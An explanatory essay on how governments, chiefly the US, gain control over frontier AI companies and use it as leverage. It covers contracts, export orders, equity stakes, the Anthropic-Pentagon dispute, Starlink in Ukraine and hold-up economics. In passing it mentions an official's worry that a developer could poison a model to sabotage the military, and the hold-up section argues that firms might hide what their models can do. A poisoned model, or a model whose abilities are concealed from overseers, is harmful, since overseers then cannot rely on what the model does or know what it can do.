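# Government control of frontier AI companies and its use as leverage between states

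## What it means for a state to control an AI company

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI systems. They sell access across borders to businesses, hospitals, public offices and armed forces. Governments buy from these companies and regulate them. In recent years some governments, especially the US government, have sought more influence over what the companies do.

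Suppose a government expects a conflict with another state, and a company under its jurisdiction supplies AI to customers in that state or to the armed forces of that state's allies. Hospitals may use the AI to read scans, firms to write software, and armed forces to plan. The government might want the company to cut these customers off, or to keep them connected so that the government can learn what they are doing. It might also threaten a cutoff and ask for something in return. Each option depends on whether the company would obey. It might refuse because it has signed contracts, because obeying would alarm customers in third countries, or because it has its own rules about what its models are for. How far can a government override those reasons, and should it be able to?

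A *frontier AI company* trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The chipmaker Nvidia is not one, but it appears in the same disputes because AI developers depend on its chips. A *research connection* is a tie between a frontier AI company and people or institutions in another country. It can be access to a model over the internet, a joint laboratory, staff, computing capacity or investment.

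Connections like these can give a government *leverage*, the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. The threat is weak if a rival supplier could replace the connection within a week, or if the government cannot make the company carry it out. When the threat works, it is an example of what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call *weaponized interdependence*, in which a state uses private networks under its jurisdiction to spy on others or cut them off.

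*State control* is a government's ability to decide what a company builds, whom it serves or who runs it. Ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) recounts how the US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Yet the LPE Project, a forum for writing on law and political economy, described the investment as "ownership without governance", designed to look nonpolitical. US Steel is the opposite case. The government's stake, which Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* calls nonfinancial, is a *golden share*, a small or nominal shareholding with special rights such as a veto or a board seat. President Trump used it within months, after US Steel announced a pause in production at a plant in Illinois. According to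 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the company's plan to keep paying the workers did not satisfy the administration.

### Two meanings of state capture

The phrase "state capture" is confusing here because it has two nearly opposite meanings. *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank paper (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), used it for private firms that secretly pay officials to shape laws and regulations. The paper drew on a 1999 survey of firms in economies that were leaving communism, and it distinguished capture from two other practices that are often lumped together with it as corruption. Firms with "influence" shape the rules without paying, typically because they are large and have old ties to the state. Administrative corruption is petty bribery connected with carrying out existing rules. In the survey, capture was largely a strategy of newer firms that lacked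 inherited influence and bought the protection incumbents already had.

Kaufmann (2024) notes in *State Capture Matters* that many scholars now also count politicians and parties as captors. Even under this broader definition, captors take control of the state's own laws and institutions.

In debates about AI, "state capture" is also used with the reverse meaning, a state taking control of a company. An older and clearer name for this is "business capture", which Yakovlev's *Evolution of Business-State Interaction in Russia* (2005) used for the informal submission of private firms to the state under Putin, following the state capture of the 1990s. Officials built up so many regulations that even a law-abiding firm was bound to break some, and then chose which firms to punish. A firm that behaved as the agency wanted could expect it to overlook violations. The oil company Yukos had openly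 funded Putin's opponents, and in late 2004 the state used tax arrears to bring its main production subsidiary back under state control.

Russia had weak courts and little political competition, so its experience is only partly comparable to that of the United States, and Yakovlev warned against overstating officials' power over firms that could expand abroad. The mechanism applies more broadly than the Russian case, since discretion over enforcement can give a government control of a company before any shares change hands. Both kinds of capture can also happen in one transaction. A company that gives the government a stake may be giving it a hold on the business, gaining a shareholder with good reason to write rules in the company's favor, or both.

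### The means of control

Governments can gain control of a company in several ways, some more intrusive than others. A less intrusive method can still do more damage. For example, an export order that closes half the world market can hurt a company far more than a state shareholder with a tenth of the stock.

The shallowest form of control is the purchase contract. A government that buys AI can write conditions into the deal. One contested condition is the *"all lawful uses" clause*, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own limits. Anthropic had brought its Claude models into classified US systems while ruling out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the company's clash in early 2026 with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense,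 which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to the question of who sets such limits, and the two sides have since litigated the dispute. A contract gives the government a model on its own terms, while the company keeps its other customers, its product plans and, on paper, the freedom to decline. Declining becomes expensive if officials respond with a *supply chain risk designation*, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which allows agencies to exclude it.

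A government can also put public pressure on a company, which requires no contract or statute. Trump called for the firing of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who hurried to the White House, and the Cato Institute attributes Intel's share issue to that pressure. The government gets a concession without issuing an order that a judge could review. The company can still legally refuse, and it has some choice over what to offer. How freely it can refuse depends on what stronger measures the government could take. A firm that needs an export license next month will read a presidential post differently from one that does not.

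An investigation gives the government documents, testimony and a threat against the company that lasts as long as the inquiry is open. The company still makes its own business decisions unless the inquiry leads to a penalty or a new law. A government also seldom acts as a single body. In November 2026 Congress was conducting several investigations of Nvidia over the suspected diversion of its chips to China, WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reported, while the White House was vouching for the company's chief executive.

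A government can use licenses and export orders to control whom a company may serve. An *export-control directive* is a US government order restricting the supply of a named technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It lets the government block sales to foreign customers or charge for permission to make them. The US banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 on national-security grounds. By August, according to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, it had lifted the ban on condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD pay the government. A company under such an order keeps its home market and its research program, but an order that covers foreign nationals can also apply to some of its employees.

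A priority order requires a company to do government work before other customers' work. The main US statute for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Computing capacity is scarce for an AI company, so an order would give the government processor time and engineers' hours that the company had promised to someone else. The company's ownership would not change, and it would still be paid for the work and keep any remaining capacity. So far, the government has used the act more mildly in AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review.

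The rights a government gets from an equity stake depend on the kind of share. Ordinary shares bring a portion of the profits and, usually, proportional voting rights. A golden share may bring a veto but little money. In both cases, the managers stay in place and must still serve the interests of the other shareholders. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of the company.

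Influence over appointments can give a government more control than a minority stake, because a chief executive who owes the job to the government may anticipate its wishes even without orders. The board still makes the decision, though, and may vote differently next time. The Council on Foreign Relations counts presidential interventions in the personnel decisions of very large firms among the signs of a new American state capitalism. In a recent example, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang in November 2026 after Trump pressed for it.

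In a seizure, the government takes ownership of the company or its assets, including its data centers, contracts and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). The owners lose the business and receive compensation where the law provides for it. The staff may not be willing to stay, however. The Cairo Review raises this risk for China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

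### The soft nationalization thesis

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, predicted that the US government would adopt means like these one at a time as its security worries grew, and would keep full seizure as a last resort. The group called this *soft nationalization*, a gradual increase in government control through contracts, orders, stakes and pressure, without a transfer of ownership. It was arguing against a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the government gathers all frontier AI work into a single effort like the Manhattan Project.

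Convergence Analysis gave practical reasons for doubting that scenario. Several of the corporations that own frontier labs were already worth more than a trillion dollars each, and they had closely integrated the labs into the rest of their business. Officials would know that a takeover would remove the competition that had helped put American companies ahead. They would also have little need for a takeover if lighter measures together met their security concerns.

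The group sketched how the combinations might escalate. If rival states began to poach top researchers, the US government would restrict those researchers' movements and place permanent liaisons inside the labs. In response to intelligence about Chinese swarms of autonomous drones, it would require security clearances and permits for advanced chips, and take seats on company boards. The group imagined a complete buyout only for a biotech startup whose AI made it easy to design targeted viruses. These scenarios were illustrations, and the group did not claim that any of them was likely. It forecast only the general pattern of piecemeal control and endorsed none of the measures.

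The term is too broad at the lower end. Many industries have government contracts and reporting rules, but nobody considers them nationalized, and a concept that covers everything from a contract to a veto over company strategy is hard to disprove. The forecast about seizure and the assumption that security concerns would drive each step are easier to test.

By December 2026 the US government had used most of these means on some technology company and, according to Klaassen, held stakes in 40 firms. It had gone less far with frontier AI companies. Besides its contract dispute with Anthropic, it had temporarily restricted access to that company's Fable 5 model in June 2026, and an executive order had created a voluntary 30-day window for agencies to examine models before release. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalization is "already underway" and that formal nationalization is not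 close. It adds that several AI executives reportedly now think the government expects them to give officials early access, so the window may not be voluntary in practice. Other developments suggest less government control. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026 relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the president has encouraged "self-policing".

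The forecast about seizure has held up so far, but the assumption about motive looks weaker. In the H20 affair, the government relaxed a control it had justified on security grounds and took money for doing so. A government that treats its powers as a source of revenue may tighten or loosen its hold on a company for reasons that have little to do with any threat.

China's government can already influence private AI labs through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, state procurement and its role in allocating computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many ways to direct a private lab has less need to seize one. On that view, China is further from formally nationalizing its labs than many Americans assume, though it is closer to controlling them in practice than the United States is.

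### Three positions

People disagree about how much control a government should have. Some think governments should control frontier AI companies because the technology is too dangerous to leave to private owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further and argues for public ownership. Others think the companies should stay independent and answer to the same general laws as other firms. Adam Thierer argues against political control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A third view is that neither a government nor a few companies should hold this much power, so it should be divided between institutions that can check one another.

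## The case for government control

Supporters of government control cite the authority of elected governments, the danger that a hostile state will steal the models, and the risk that a supplier will withdraw its model in wartime. These three arguments would justify different amounts of control, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Legitimacy

Voters can remove a government that uses force badly, but not a supplier's chief executive. People who make the legitimacy argument conclude from this that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI, within limits that legislators set, and that suppliers should not add limits of their own.

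In February 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told reporters that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already applied this principle to purchasing in the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, dated January 9, where he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with his policy.

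Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, explained why even a modest restriction worries the Pentagon's defenders. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he wrote that a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defense sounds simple but requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive. Whoever decides whether an aircraft carrier group is defensive when the country whose coast it sits off considers it a threat, for example, is making military policy. Luckey applied the same principle to foreign customers, telling Fortune (2026) that he would follow the US government's decisions on whom he could sell to because otherwise executives would have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". If he is right, the government's authority covers a company's research connections abroad as well as its military contracts. Luckey has a commercial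 interest in agreeing with the Pentagon because he sells to it, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Michael described the same difficulty in his negotiations with Anthropic. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had inherited 25 pages of terms, including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes. By his account, he asked Anthropic's negotiators about a drone swarm descending on a sleeping base, and they granted an exception. When he asked about hypersonic missiles that would leave 90 seconds to respond, they said that might be an exception too, but that he should call whenever he needed one. Anthropic called this account "patently false". Whichever account is accurate, Michael had a reasonable worry about writing exceptions in advance for a department of three million people.

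Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agreed with Luckey about democracy but based his own defense of the government on power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson asked readers to take the comparison literally. If AI becomes that powerful, he argued, a company with the final say over its use will have a power base that could rival the US military, and no state will tolerate that. He concluded that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson did not want the company destroyed, and he did not think current models were that powerful. But AI companies' own warnings make his argument hard for them to dismiss. According to Foretek (2026), a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI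 when it backed the Pentagon in court in November.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long favored government oversight of AI, thinks Thompson slides from predicting what powerful governments do to accepting it. Wiblin (2026) also doubts that the government acted out of fear that private companies were building something like nuclear weapons. A government with that fear would presumably regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for legislation. It would have little reason to single out one supplier in a contract dispute.

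A more serious problem for the legitimacy argument is that the law may permit things no legislator considered. In Amodei's example, which Stratechery reproduces, the government can buy detailed commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The labor of sifting such records by hand used to protect most of the population. A capable model could combine them into a picture of each person's life across a whole country, and the purchases would still be legal.

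Someone also has to decide what "lawful" means. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's memorandum does not settle who decides. The lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress could each claim that authority. If the executive's lawyers decide, often in secret, the "all lawful uses" clause limits the government only as much as those lawyers choose. Nguyen's coauthor Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of the memorandum's language on accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it.

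Supporters of the Pentagon can reply that Congress should fix bad laws. If suppliers fill the gaps, whichever company wins the contract sets the country's surveillance policy, and the next company may not object to surveillance at all. Thompson accepts that AI removes old protections and wants new laws and stronger oversight. Amodei largely shares that goal. Compact quotes him saying that a private company and the Pentagon should not have to argue this out and that Congress needs to act, though it "doesn't move fast". So the two sides disagree mainly about who decides in the meantime. John Gruber (2026), who sympathizes with Thompson, observes that Congress has been absent from the affair. That weakens Michael's claim that existing rules already express the democratic will. Public opinion doesn't help him much either. In a YouGov/Economist poll cited by Wiblin, Americans were nearly twice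 as likely to support companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants.

The reply seems to be a good enough argument against giving a company a permanent veto over military policy, but it doesn't justify government control of the company. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse them and buy from someone else. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution was "to cancel the contract". To justify compulsion, a supporter needs a further premise, such as Thompson's claim about power or the claim that no adequate substitute exists.

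### Security

The security argument for government control is that it would protect models from theft. A trained model is a file, so a spy who copies its weights obtains the result of an enormous training run for almost nothing. Proponents argue that a determined foreign intelligence service can break into an ordinary technology company, and that only a state can provide the vetting, counterintelligence and guarded sites needed to stop it. If they are right, the most capable models belong inside a state project.

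Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried that a rival could steal training methods as well as model weights, and use the methods to train its own models. He thought the labs were far from ready to prevent this, and noted that Google DeepMind had given its own security the lowest rating on its published scale. He wrote that proper protection would require data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances, and researchers working in rooms built for handling secrets. He doubted that a startup could do this alone while competing to release products.

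Aschenbrenner expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, but did not think it would need a formal seizure. The labs and cloud companies might join "voluntarily", under heavy pressure, and then work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He argued from legitimacy as well as security, because he thought something as powerful as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) should answer to a military chain of command and constitutional checks.

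His deadline has not passed, but the US government has so far taken a different approach. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to partner with "willing" companies. Agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, test systems by attacking them, and improve the physical security of data centers. Trump compared the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but it applies AI to scientific research and leaves the AI labs privately owned.

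The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a state program mainly because it was concerned that China might develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Theft was a secondary concern. In the first of 32 recommendations issued on November 19, 2024, the Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, according to MeriTalk. The plan was less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggested. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and for priority in military supply chains, and Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the plan as a public-private partnership.

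Congress has not created the program. A year later, the Commission was urging lawmakers to fund a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). A government takeover still appears in contingency planning. The Cairo Review notes that a recent draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

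A state project might not be safer, because it would gather the most valuable models and methods in one place and alert every foreign intelligence service to their location. The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and strict limits on who could know what. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy. Centralizing could also make rivals try harder. The Cairo Review argues that the more American labs look like part of a national security project, the more reason Beijing has to hedge and to bring its own labs closer to the state.

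Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that foreign intelligence services are already trying to steal the technology, and that one fortified site is easier to defend than half a dozen companies with thousands of employees and millions of customers. They can also say that security doesn't have to be perfect, because delaying a theft by two years might matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly.

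There is a strong argument that AI companies need government help with security, but a much weaker one that they need government control. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, found that a lab would probably need assistance from the national security community to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and the White House memorandum refers to security research that private companies "cannot undertake alone". But agencies can offer vetting and intelligence to a company they do not run, and Congress could make security standards compulsory without choosing the company's customers or products. To show that a state project is necessary, its supporters would have to demonstrate that these measures would fail against a serious attacker and that a state project would succeed, and nobody has publicly done either.

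### Reliability

A commander who plans an operation around an AI model needs it to work throughout, but a private supplier might withdraw the model, restrict it or change how it behaves. Some supporters of government control therefore argue that the government must control any system its forces depend on, at least enough to stop the supplier from interfering with it.

Michael traced his alarm to the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. US forces had used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a defense software company. Michael told Pirate Wires that an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir how Claude had been used, and seemed to imply that Anthropic might pull the software or add a restriction if it disapproved. Anthropic called the account false and said it had raised no concerns with partners beyond routine technical discussions. According to Fortune (2026),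 Michael also suggested in a podcast interview that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military.

None of this was an actual interruption. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission, and Wiblin says the contract did not allow it to cut off the military suddenly. Still, a buyer can reasonably worry about an interruption that hasn't happened yet. Eastman (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the D.C. Circuit accepted that worry in September 2026. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a fielded system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

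### Starlink near Crimea

The war in Ukraine is a better test, because a private supplier did refuse a request from an army that depended on it. SpaceX began sending terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces soon relied on them to communicate and guide drones. SpaceX, governments and donors shared the cost, and the Pentagon had no contract of its own for the service.

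In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection near the coast and the attack failed. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, which runs Starlink, had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometers of Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction and explained that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea. Musk later added that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

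In the first version, a supplier secretly withdrew a service that an army was using, which is what Michael fears. In the corrected version, the supplier declined to extend its service to a new area, and American law may have supported that decision. Even so, one executive's opinion about the risk of escalation helped decide whether an attack could go ahead.

A separate allegation would be more damaging if true. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in late September 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive, and that at least a hundred terminals had gone dark in areas that included part of the Kherson region. Reuters relied on three people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

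In autumn 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over funding for its service in Ukraine, but Musk publicly dropped the demand in October. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for the service. SpaceX also developed Starshield, a version for government customers, and Isaacson wrote that this arrangement let the US government determine how the services were used. The government therefore bought much of the control it wanted, and SpaceX stayed private.

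For an ally, a service that the US government controls may be no more reliable than one controlled by Elon Musk. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators, while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting its access to Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Musk denied the report.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is the standard example of a supplier withdrawing from a government project. The Pentagon created it in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google provided some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 demanding that the company leave the project. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

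The Pentagon lost a supplier it wanted because of a revolt that no official could control. But Google let the contract run out, with months of notice, rather than cutting off the service in the middle of an operation, and other companies took over. Palantir became the main contractor, and Maven grew into a widely used military targeting system. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Michael treats the episode as encouraging. In February 2026, he told reporters he hoped Anthropic would drop its restrictions and keep working with the military, as Google eventually did, Breaking Defense reported.

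### Would several suppliers be enough?

Maven suggests that the government could address the reliability problem more cheaply by buying from several companies. The US government has largely adopted this approach. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon reached agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. In the same document, the administration blames its predecessor for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Hegseth's January strategy also requires modular systems, in which the military can replace one company's component without help from the main contractor.

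Supporters of stronger control can point to how badly the government's attempt to replace Anthropic went. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Fortune reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran. A source quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) said Claude seemed ahead of its rivals in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations. A second supplier is little use in an emergency if its model can't do the job or soldiers have never trained with it. The episode is also evidence against stronger control, since the president ordered the military to give up Claude while Anthropic was still willing to provide it.

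The number of AI suppliers may also fall. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes a 1993 Pentagon dinner for executives of leading defense contractors, later known as "the Last Supper". Officials warned them that budgets would shrink and that many firms would have to merge. In the following decades, the number of major aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to five. AI companies could consolidate too, because training frontier models is expensive, and many already depend on the same few cloud providers.

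Having several suppliers protects the government well against one company's refusal, provided that the others are nearly as good and already connected to military systems. It offers little protection when one company has a capability that nobody else can match, as SpaceX did in Ukraine in 2022. Even then, the government could ask for long notice periods and a copy of the model on its own servers, where the supplier could not switch it off. Those terms would secure the version the government already had, but would not oblige the company to build the next one. A government that wanted that guarantee would need much more control over the company.

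## The case for independent companies under general law

People who want AI companies to stay independent think the government should bind them by *general law*, meaning published rules that apply to every firm in the same position and that a firm can challenge in court. Within those rules, a company may set its own terms and turn down business, and supporters accept that a buyer cannot oblige it to build the next model. Former national security officials wrote in a brief supporting Anthropic, quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the company may configure its products "as it sees fit for lawful uses" and that the Pentagon may refuse to contract with it.

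Supporters of this view disagree about how much the rules should demand. Free-market think tanks want few AI-specific rules and expect competition to do most of what regulation would otherwise do. Anthropic and, more recently, OpenAI want rules strong enough to restrain the development of the most capable models. I'll call these the market branch and the safety branch.

### Competition instead of political direction

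Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute starts from the idea that competition is a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which firms, designs or uses of AI will succeed, and some of today's leading companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which uses were acceptable. Thierer rejects outright ownership and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships) for the same reason. Even a small government stake gives managers a reason to please a shareholder that also regulates them.

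He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it already relies on. In the late 1970s President Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn decided that the airlines' hold on the agency was too strong to break, and he worked with Congress to dismantle the agency.

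Thierer finds the same pattern in a century of American communications policy. The government owned the airwaves and licensed private broadcasters to use them, while regulators controlled prices and entry. He says this protected regional and national monopolies from competition and kept new options from consumers. Licensing also gave officials power over speech. Thierer's current example is Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. The broadcasters are private companies, but they must serve "the public interest", a phrase vague enough for the chairman to interpret as he likes. Thierer expects officials with similar power over AI companies to use it to influence what the models tell people.

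A follow-up, the R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, adds the case of Deutsche Telekom. Germany privatized the company in 1996 but kept a large stake. The company then lobbied for rules that protected its copper network, and German broadband fell behind Scandinavia's. This is weak evidence against state shareholding, since the Swedish and Norwegian governments also kept large stakes in their former telephone monopolies, Telia and Telenor. R Street also concedes that Airbus, which European governments created to challenge American aircraft makers, produced competitive planes, but it blames political interference for the A380's costly delays.

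The licensing history is better evidence, but most of it concerns private firms under specialized regulators, so it counts against an AI licensing agency at least as much as against public ownership. General law can also be forceful. The US government used antitrust law, which applies across the economy, to break up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984.

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the Cato Institute, extend the argument to powers the government already has. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, they ask Congress to stop agencies from using regulation, procurement, export controls or informal pressure to favor particular companies. For safety and security, they would rely on voluntary frameworks, which don't bind companies that decline to join. Thierer would allow generally applicable regulations, but neither he nor the Cato writers explain how the government should stop a reckless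 company from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Strong powers under a fixed procedure

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and have an independent evaluator examine them. The developers would test for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. A government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

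Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to keep these powers from being abused. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessor's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them.

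Two days after Anthropic published the framework in June 2026, the government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic shut both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and it said other public models could find the same software flaws. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied in a post quoted by LBC (2026) that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

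Anthropic made its technical claims as an interested party. The Institute for Law & AI took no position on whether the order was wise, because the answer depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. This uncertainty is a good argument for the safety branch's procedure, because if the government had needed to persuade a judge, outsiders would not have to choose between an unexplained order and the company's account of it.

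The companies also want a statute because a firm that holds back alone risks falling behind its competitors. On November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He asked Congress to create a power to halt dangerous development and to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. In a memo published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

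### The former officials' brief

On October 20, 2026, 17 former senior national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling for the Pentagon in the Anthropic case, arguing on security grounds that companies should be free to set limits. According to MeriTalk, the signatories include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice.

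The officials argued that AI developers will stop building safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The government would then have to choose from products that are less safe. It would also lose access to good ones, and the officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos for cybersecurity. They also objected to the procedure. A proper finding starts with a specific threat and considers alternatives, but Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination. In the officials' view, he decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

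The signatories had served under both parties, though the best known worked for Democratic presidents. Two of the three appeals judges had found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The brief's claim about safeguards is also a prediction. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the designation, so the terms its competitors agree to in their contracts will be a better test of that claim.

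### The hold-up argument

Economists call it *hold-up* when one party to a deal waits until the other has made an investment it can't recover, and then demands better terms. Raymond Vernon described a version of this in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his study of multinational companies. A government that wants a mine offers a foreign company generous terms to build it. Once the company has invested, it can't move the mine elsewhere, and the government can raise taxes or demand a share. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms become out of date once the company has invested.

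An invented example shows why the threat matters before anyone carries it out. Suppose an AI company can spend $10 billion on a model and a secure data center designed for government work:

1. Under the agreed terms, the project will earn $13 billion after running costs, for a profit of $3 billion.
2. Once the company has spent the money, the government demands new terms that cut those earnings to $6 billion.
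3. The company accepts. It will lose $4 billion overall, but if it walks away it will lose all $10 billion.
4. A company that sees this coming will take it into account before investing. If *p* is the probability of the new demand, expected earnings are 13 − 7*p* billion dollars. They fall below the $10 billion cost once *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

If the company could instead put the same $10 billion into a commercial product that would safely earn $11.5 billion, it would prefer that product once *p* passed about 21%. So a company that cares only about expected profit will give up government work at a much lower *p* than it would take to make it stop investing.

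A company may also have a reason to hide what its models can do. After Anthropic announced Mythos's cyber abilities in April 2026, the government took a series of steps that ended in export controls, according to the Center for American Progress. Another company might conclude that it should test less thoroughly or announce less. That would hurt the government, which needs to know about dangerous capabilities early.

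There is little evidence that any of this has happened. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* predicted that the June order would make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work at the labs. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks. In November, Anthropic went public in what The Business Times calls the biggest initial offering in history. Investors could have known about both the order and the Pentagon's designation, but they may have thought a repeat unlikely or paid less than they otherwise would have. Anthropic has also kept disclosing what its models can do. On November 30, it said that unreleased Claude models had found a new, though still impractical, way to attack encryption standards meant to last for decades.

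An AI company is also in a better position than a mine owner. A mine keeps producing after relations with the government worsen, but a model quickly becomes outdated, and a government that mistreats the developer may not get the next one. Hold-up can work in the other direction too, as the Pentagon feared after it came to depend on Claude.

General law reduces a company's risk without removing it, because Congress can also change a statute after the company has invested. But a new statute must pass both chambers and would apply to the company's competitors too, so it is poorly suited to forcing a concession from one firm.

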